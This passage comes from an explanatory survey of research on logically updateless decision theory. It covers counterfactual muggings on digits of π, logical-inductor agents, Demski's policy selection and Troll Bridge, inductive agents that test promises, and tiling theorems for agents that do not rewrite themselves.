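*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, a post from May 2017, sets the first obstacle aside by assuming that the agent can correctly work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, and considers whether the second would then disappear. It would not do so by itself, since even a correct account of the alternatives wouldn't imply that paying the mugger could have made an even digit odd.

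The proposal is to consider a sequence of muggings together, each using the next digit of π, where about half the digits are even. An agent that always pays loses $100 on each even digit and receives $10,000 on each odd one. It averages $4,950 per mugging, as it would with a fair coin, while an agent that always refuses gets nothing.

The agent has a finite list of strategies and a small fixed margin. In each round, it calculates the average utility that each strategy would have earned over the previous rounds. If another strategy's average exceeds its current strategy's by more than the margin, it switches. The margin keeps it from alternating forever between two strategies that are almost equally good. If the averages take too long to calculate, a logical inductor can estimate them, and the estimates have the same limits as the averages.

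A theorem shows that the agent's long-run average is at most the margin below that of the best strategy on the list, provided that every strategy's average converges and that mistakes in finitely many early rounds don't affect the long-run average. Eventually the averages hardly move, so the agent stops switching and acts like one of the strategies on the list from then on. In the hidden-bit problem, if all four policies are on the list and the margin is below 0.0025, the agent will settle on the policy worth 0.0575.

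A reader suggested that averaging introduces artificial uncertainty about mathematics. The reply was that the agent acts more as if it didn't know which problem in the sequence it was facing than as if it had forgotten a particular digit. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* had made a similar observation in 2009, that if the position of the digit is random, the choice of position plays the same role as the coin toss.

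The main weakness is that the answer depends on the sequence. Suppose the sequence contains only the muggings in which the digit is even. Paying then averages −$100 and refusing averages zero, so the agent refuses, even though the situation it faces is the same. The sequence has the same role as the prior in updateless decision theory, and *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* offers only the rule of thumb that a broader sequence is better when there is no other information. It might be possible to do well on several sequences at once if none of them is part of another, but the even digits are part of the full sequence of digits. The agent also ignores the lasting effects of any single decision, which is dangerous if one early mistake can have permanent effects.

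### Is there a world in which the digit is different?

By 2018 some people working on the problem doubted that full updatelessness about computations was achievable. They objected that there may be no fact about what an agent would do if a digit of π were different.

The predictor in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* finds out what the agent would do if a computation had a different result by editing the agent's program. Suppose the program computes the 10,001st digit of π and hands over $100 if it is odd. The digit is 5, so running the program unchanged can't show what it would do with an even digit. The predictor replaces the test "is the digit odd?" with "false" and runs the altered program, which keeps the money. This works because the program uses the digit in only one place.

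Almost every part of a logical inductor involves the digit. Some traders compute π by well-known methods and others by methods nobody has invented yet. Some estimate it by random sampling, some work on encrypted numbers, and some repeatedly check their own calculations and report an error if they find tampering. To change the digit throughout the market, the predictor would have to falsify all of these calculations, then the mathematics connected with them, and eventually all of mathematics. This would be like asking what a program would output if the standard matrix factorization it uses did not exist.

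A predictor could alter only the calculations of π that it recognizes, but then the agent's payoff would depend on how the agent calculates π. In a world where the true digit is 1, the predictor pays an agent that would hand over money if the digit were 0.

- In one agent's market, the rich traders compute π in ways the predictor doesn't recognize. In the simulation, this agent still believes that the digit is 1, so a request for money tells it that the situation isn't real. It pays, which costs it nothing in reality, and the real agent collects the reward.
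- In the other agent's market, the predictor successfully alters the rich traders' calculations. The simulated agent believes that the digit is 0 and refuses to pay, so the real agent gets nothing.

It seems unfair to blame the second agent's decision theory for this. A commenter on the 2009 post had already argued that there is no objective answer to what a given program would do if the digit were even. An agent that knew how the predictor worked would rewrite itself to suit the predictor, so no decision procedure would be reflectively stable if such problems counted.

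This is awkward because many decision theorists have relied on such hypotheticals. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argued that a decision theory for agents that are part of their own environment needs them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes them as "not yet mathematically well-defined" and tries to get similar behavior from Bayesian inference instead.

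The doubters also argued that an agent shouldn't want to ignore everything it learns. In their example, the agent can look at a fair auxiliary bit before a mugging that depends on another bit. The two bits match with probability 75%. The predictor pays $2 if the second bit is 1, provided the agent would have paid $1 if it were 0. An agent that always pays expects

0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50.

Now suppose the agent looks at the auxiliary bit. If that bit is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If it is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25, so the agent should refuse. Each case has probability one half, so it now expects $0.625.

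Looking helps here because the predictor holds the auxiliary bit at its actual value when it considers what the agent would have done. If the predictor let the auxiliary bit change along with the second one, the agent would do better to choose its policy before looking. In general, an agent does at least as well by learning whatever the predictor holds fixed before choosing a policy. The proof uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't strictly cover logical inductors.

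Demski and colleagues later made the same point with a coin of unknown bias that the predictor tosses several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. The agent decides whether to pay $10 on heads and can receive $100 on tails. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration it actually saw, the agent should estimate the bias and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the demonstration and pay. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, but it isn't clear how, partly because it isn't obvious what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

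One commenter replied to the doubters that the muggings of interest involve digits the agent cannot compute in advance, so a universal inductor wouldn't know them either. Another commenter described a mugging that requires no surgery. Suppose nobody can learn anything about the parity of the 10^10th digit of π in 10^5 steps of computation, but everyone can compute the digit in 10^100 steps. While everyone is still limited to 10^5 steps, the predictor estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1, given that the digit is odd. Once everyone has had 10^100 steps, the predictor pays $10 with probability p if the digit is even. If it is odd, the agent may pay the $1. At the outset, an agent certain to pay expects to gain $4.50, while one certain to refuse expects nothing.

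The predictor in this example only has to estimate a conditional probability before it knows the answer, so it never has to imagine false mathematics. Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem is similar, because the axioms of arithmetic are consistent with either value of b_n and the predictor commits before it learns which is correct. The objection therefore undermines muggings that rely on altering the agent's mathematics, but not Garrabrant's example.

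## Attempts at a solution from late 2017 to 2026

The exploring agent in the Newcomb-like case keeps taking the 10 because it only learns what happens when it takes the 5 unexpectedly. In *Predictable Exploration*, Abram Demski suggested letting predictors anticipate the exploration. If the market had predicted the 5 on the days when the agent explored by taking it, the agent could have learned that taking the 5 reliably gives a good payoff.

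If the agent explores on a schedule simple enough for everyone to work out, its own logical inductor can predict the schedule too. The inductor's probability for the agent's actual action each day gets close to 1, so estimating the value of any other action again means dividing by a number close to zero. A simple schedule also does badly in games. An opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who can see that the agent is about to cooperate can defect, so the agent learns not to cooperate.

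To address the trouble with games, Demski proposed exploring policies instead of actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the opponent's probability of cooperating. Suppose it adds 0.01, and the payoffs are the same as before (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 for a lone defector). An opponent that never cooperates averages 1.02 against NicerBot, while one that cooperates 99% of the time averages 2.01. An opponent that can see the policy therefore has a reason to cooperate, and the agent learns that being NicerBot works well. But Demski expected the ordinary logical inductor agent to defect anyway, and a shrewder opponent might defect on purpose until the agent tried an even more generous policy.

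Demski has the agent decide using an earlier stage of the market so that it can't foresee its own exploration. This alone would also make the agent less intelligent, so the agent uses the early market only to choose a policy, which it then applies to information from a later market.

### An early market picks the policy

Demski worked this out in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* in December 2017. On day n, the agent does the following:

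1. It runs the logical inductor to an earlier stage f(n), where f grows without limit but more slowly than n.
2. It uses the prices at that stage to estimate its utility conditional on each policy in a finite list. A policy is a program that reads the day-n prices and outputs an action.
3. It adopts the policy with the highest estimate, except when it explores by adopting another one.
4. It runs the inductor to stage n, feeds those prices to the policy, and takes the resulting action.

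If f(n) were √n, for example, the agent would use the market of day 100 to choose its policy for day 10,000. One possible policy is "Take the action that looks best on day n", so the agent can still base its decision on the later market.

The list of policies has to keep growing so that it eventually includes the best one. But if it grows too fast, the policy with the highest estimate will often be one the market has overestimated. With slower growth, a trader can make money by betting against all the policies near the top, which corrects the estimates. Demski thought that a suitable rate of growth very likely exists but did not work it out.

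Like the earlier exploring agent, this agent solves the five-and-ten problem by trying each policy often enough to learn what that policy yields.

It also pays the counterfactual mugger, provided the market at stage f(n) cannot yet predict the digit of π. That market gives odd and even equal probability, so the expected value is $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing. By stage n the market's prices may show that the digit is even, but the policy chosen at stage f(n) still requires paying the $100. In Garrabrant's hidden-bit problem, a market used to choose a policy before the bit arrives can likewise learn to rank the policy worth 0.0575 highest.

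The third case is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that has less computing power than the agent. An ordinary logical inductor agent can work out exactly what such a predictor will do, so it treats the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor then learns to leave the opaque box empty. An agent that chooses its policy early enough avoids this, because the predictor can rerun the computation that chose the policy and respond to it. The early market therefore learns that a policy of taking only the opaque box earns $1 million. If the predictor fills the box whenever it sees at least a 95% chance that the agent will leave the $1,000, the agent can do slightly better by taking both boxes just under 5% of the time, for an average of almost $1,000,050.

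An agent that uses policy selection also refuses to pay the researcher who sends the letter about the stock-market scandal. The chance of a scandal is 0.4% whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse. A policy of paying loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is one, or $100.2 million on average. A policy of refusing loses $150 million when there is a scandal and nothing otherwise, or $0.6 million on average.

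Demski nevertheless called the method "just a dirty trick", partly because it offers no principled way to choose f. A slower f makes the agent pay up on easier digits, but also makes it take longer to arrive at reasonable policies. A reader suggested adding another stage, so that the market at f(f(n)) determines how the market at f(n) chooses. Another reader replied that this gives more protection against learning too much, but also more power to an even less informed market.

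The agent also cannot change its policy once it has chosen one. Following that policy may lead it to work out what a better policy would do and copy it, but nothing guarantees this. Demski wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use and still endorse its own way of deciding, and he did not expect policy selection to produce one.

### Troll Bridge

Policy selection does not seem to solve the following problem for any choice of f. An agent can stay on its side of a river and get a utility of 0.5, or cross a bridge and get 1. If the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets 0.

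If the agent starts out believing that crossing is bad, it will cross only when it explores. The bridge collapses every time, which seems to confirm the belief. But even an agent that starts out with the correct belief appears to end up refusing to cross. Demski credits the argument for this mainly to Sam Eisenstat. It uses Löb's theorem in the same way as the spurious proof about the $10 note. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

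1. Suppose the early market has seen a proof of C, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses either because crossing looked better or because it is exploring.
3. Crossing can't have looked better. A market that has seen a proof of C values crossing at about 0 and staying at 0.5.
4. So the agent is exploring, the troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. A proof of C would therefore make C true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove C.

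Once the proof reaches the early market, the agent stops crossing except to explore, and then the bridge does collapse. A slower f only delays this, because the proof will eventually reach the early market as long as f keeps growing.

Demski had not checked this sketch in detail. One commenter doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to 1 as soon as the deductive process proves a sentence, that trader immediately loses all its money. Demski expected much the same result if prices merely rise quickly after a proof, but agreed that someone should check.

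*Musings on Exploration* objects that Troll Bridge is unfair, because one can design a similar trap for almost any agent that learns by experiment. For example, some learning algorithms give a bonus to actions they know little about, and a troll could destroy the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing is above some threshold. Randomized experiments are one of the best ways to find out what causes what, so we shouldn't expect an agent to do well in a world that punishes it for running them.

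The post made an exception for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and takes the best action under that hypothesis. Such an agent has no separate exploration rule for the troll to detect. But a commenter pointed out that it still randomizes, and the reply conceded that a troll could destroy the bridge whenever crossing is not the agent's highest-ranked action.

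The objection is convincing for an agent that starts with the wrong belief and has to experiment. It is less convincing as an answer to the Löb argument, in which the agent already knows that crossing the bridge deliberately is safe but still reasons itself out of crossing.

### The race to decide first

By June 2019 Demski had begun to question the goal itself. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* suggests that updateless decision theory may be "wrong in spirit rather than only in detail". Thinking for longer is a kind of updating, so an agent that refuses to update has to rely on the market's unreliable early beliefs. At a minimum, those beliefs would have to reflect how unreliable they are, so that the agent would know not to choose a policy yet.

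The other reason concerns games such as Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. An updateless agent can commit to driving straight, and an opponent that responds to what it sees will swerve. But if both drivers are updateless, each wants to commit before learning anything about the other. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each driver also has less time to decide, even though choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing an action.

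Agents usually learn from past games how others tend to play, which helps them coordinate, and an agent that sets its experience aside loses this help. Demski still thought it worth being updateless about facts observed in the world, but no longer thought this made sense for the results of computations. Demski was also uncomfortable with treating the two differently, doubting that they could be clearly separated.

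### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld and colleagues took a different approach to the first obstacle. They considered maximizing expected utility with a logical inductor's prices but rejected it for the reason Garrabrant had given. Their agents, called boundedly rational inductive agents, don't need an estimate for every action they don't take.

In each round, such an agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent has to meet two conditions:

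- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. On those tests, the total reward minus the total promised must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

These conditions rule out an agent that takes the 5 forever in Garrabrant's five-and-ten example. Suppose a hypothesis recommends the 10 and promises a reward of 1. An agent that estimates 0.5 every day rejects this hypothesis every day, so it has to test it. Every test yields exactly the promised reward, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to 1, and to justify that estimate it must take the 10 on nearly every day. The rich trader has no counterpart here, because a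 hypothesis can't influence the agent just by predicting a low reward for an option it doesn't recommend.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid, and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. The total allowance per round shrinks to zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, so even one that has run out of money can eventually bid again. As with density-zero exploration, the agent never stops testing, but the loss from testing per round shrinks to zero. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and they prove that this extra time is necessary.

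They also proved that if the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least a certain amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that amount. It follows that the agent learns to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor. In Garrabrant's version, where the predictor can't foresee exploration, the only guaranteed amounts are 0.005 for taking the 5 and 0.010 for taking the 10, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agent doing as badly as Garrabrant's.

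When two of these agents play each other, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each more than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these patterns include mutual cooperation, but also ones in which both get barely more than 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will cooperate.

None of this removes the second obstacle. In the hidden-bit problem, a hypothesis that recommends taking the 10 when the bit is 0 and promises a reward of 0.010 always delivers it. Taking the 5 on those days yields less, and the agent does not credit that choice with the bonus it earns when the bit is 1.

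### Early beliefs that can answer later questions

In *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) returned to the second obstacle and proposed a way to run updateless decision theory on limited computing power. An ordinary logical inductor produces a finite list of prices each day, but a later self may need the early market's price for a sentence that wasn't on the list. Part of the proposal is to replace the list with an algorithm that can compute, at any later time, the price the early market would have assigned to any sentence.

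The algorithm may spend time on a question in proportion to the question's length. Writing down the position of the trillionth digit of π takes 13 digits, and the quadrillionth takes 16. The algorithm therefore gets only slightly more time for the harder question, and far too little to compute either digit, so the agent pays a mugger who bets on either one. If the mugger instead bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent sees the answer at once and keeps its money. The rule thus settles how much an agent should know when it chooses, but that amount depends on how the mugger phrases the question. A mugger who took months to write out a digit's position as 1 + 1 + 1 + … would give the agent enough time to compute the digit and refuse.

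Two features of ordinary logical inductors stand in the way. A trader can look at the price of any sentence before betting on another, so the market has to find all its prices together, which is impossible if there are infinitely many. The market also has to check that each trader can afford all its bets.

The solution is to sort the sentences into infinitely many levels, with all sentences of length k on level k. A trader's bets on level k can depend only on prices on that level and lower ones, from the same day or earlier. The market therefore has to solve only finitely many problems to find the prices on any given level. Traders start with their money on the lowest level and move it up. On each level, a trader can spend only what it has brought up and what it left there the day before, so there is no need to check its bets on higher levels. When a bet pays off, the trader receives its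 winnings on the lowest level.

Under these restrictions, a trader can no longer correct the price of a short sentence by looking at a longer one, which blocks some of the usual arguments that a market's beliefs must be consistent with each other. Traders that carry a lot of money to very high floors also have to wait a very long time to get it back, so they can bet only on rare days. As a result, the early market's beliefs about extremely long sentences may be worthless. A trader can also move a price while risking almost nothing, so the market may greatly overestimate how much one decision affects others. Auctions might fix this, because bidders have to put up the full value they claim, but no one has worked out the details.

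Diffractor planned ten posts and promised the algorithm in the eighth. Five had appeared by December 2025.

### How long to go on ignoring a fact

In February 2024 one of Demski's collaborators argued that updatelessness cannot be a general solution to problems between agents that predict each other. Learning a fact sometimes helps an agent, but others can exploit the agent if its actions depend on that fact. The agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If that decision depends on the facts, they have already influenced the agent, and if it doesn't, the agent is simply being updateless.

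A critic replied that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it responds to whatever it learns in the way its earlier self would have wanted. The collaborator agreed, but said the earlier self still has to decide in advance which facts should matter, and may decide badly. Another participant was willing to give up on muggings about mathematics, and held that an agent should update on the results of its computations and be updateless only about its observations. That would leave Garrabrant's second obstacle unsolved and accept the losses.

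Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* defended a compromise in August 2024. Suppose the mugger comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the mugger would have paid $10,000 a week to an agent that would have handed over the $100 after losing the toss. Under updateless decision theory, the agent should keep paying forever, since the bet is as good as it was the first time. Demski expected many people to feel foolish by the hundredth week, especially if the mugger had used a digit of π instead of a coin.

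A second example shows why the choice of prior matters. An agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update on everything. An updateless agent with this prior will refuse to pay the mugger on Earth because a policy of paying would lose it the lizards' reward, however much evidence it has that it lives on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn, but a broad prior is likely to contain something like the lizards.

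Demski suggested, among other things, that at time t the agent should choose its policy using everything it had observed up to an earlier time g(t), where g grows without limit. An agent lagging 100 weeks behind would pay the returning mugger for about 100 weeks and then stop, but it would keep paying a mugger who tossed a new coin every week. Demski did not endorse this as a firm rule of rationality.

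The essay also gives the main objection, which is that an agent that knows it will eventually update has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it won't. Demski answered that nobody had shown that updateless agents would not rewrite themselves either. A theorem showing that a kind of agent won't rewrite itself is called a tiling theorem, and in August 2024 Demski knew of none for updateless decision theory. That November, in *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski mentioned a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction.

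### Agents that leave themselves alone

Demski and colleagues sketched tiling theorems for two versions of updateless decision theory in March 2025. In the simpler version, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. The theorem assumes that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's utility depends on what it does and not on how it came to do it. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same behavior without rewriting. Under the fairness assumption, the two policies have equal utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. This is a weak result, because an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start never has to trust a later self.

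In the other version, the agent chooses each action separately when the time comes, still using its original probabilities. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses either a green or a red button, then does so again with no memory of the first time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too.

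One theorem simply assumes such traps away. A stronger one replaces that assumption with five others:

- **Fairness about single changes.** Rewriting one future choice is worth exactly as much as making that choice anyway.
- **Limited rewriting.** Each act of rewriting changes the response to just one observation and can't force further rewriting.
- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that its best choice in one situation will also be part of the best pair of choices for that situation and any other.
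- **Knowledge of its own rule.** The agent knows that it will choose by this decision theory, though not which actions it will take.
- **Faith in its own optimization.** The agent expects the choice its calculation will recommend to be at least as valuable as the best choice available.

Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

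The theorems don't cover uncertainty about computations, though Demski and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds there. They say that logical induction as it stands doesn't support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. Martín Soto and Demski specified a version in 2023 by adding further conditions, but Demski and colleagues called it "not a very good one" in their 2025 paper, and it did not lead to a tiling theorem.

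The conjecture relies partly on a construction by Eisenstat called Bayesian logical induction. It assigns new prices to sentences that are too long for anyone to trade yet, including sentences that list all of tomorrow's prices. The agent can then treat tomorrow's price list as an observation, and today's price of a sentence φ has to satisfy

P_today(φ) = Σ P_today(tomorrow's price list is Q) × (price of φ in Q),

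where the sum runs over the possible lists Q. For example, if two lists are equally likely and price φ at 0.9 and 0.3, today's price must be 0.6. This gives a logical inductor probabilities for the future states of its own beliefs, which a policy needs. But a market that is certain its prices will never change also satisfies the equation, so the agent needs further conditions to make these probabilities sensible.

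*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the strongest assumption of the 2025 theorem. The agent may misjudge the value of its own optimization, as long as the error averages out to zero as the agent learns. The result still requires the logical inductor to satisfy a further condition.

In the later essay *coherent care*, Demski is still looking for the next tiling theorem. Demski argues that updateless decision theory gives the best policy for a very broad class of problems, but only if someone supplies the right prior for each. Causal and evidential decision theory don't need this, because they work from what the agent believes when it acts. In Demski's view, one of the main open questions for supporters of the updateless approach is what an agent's prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should already contain.
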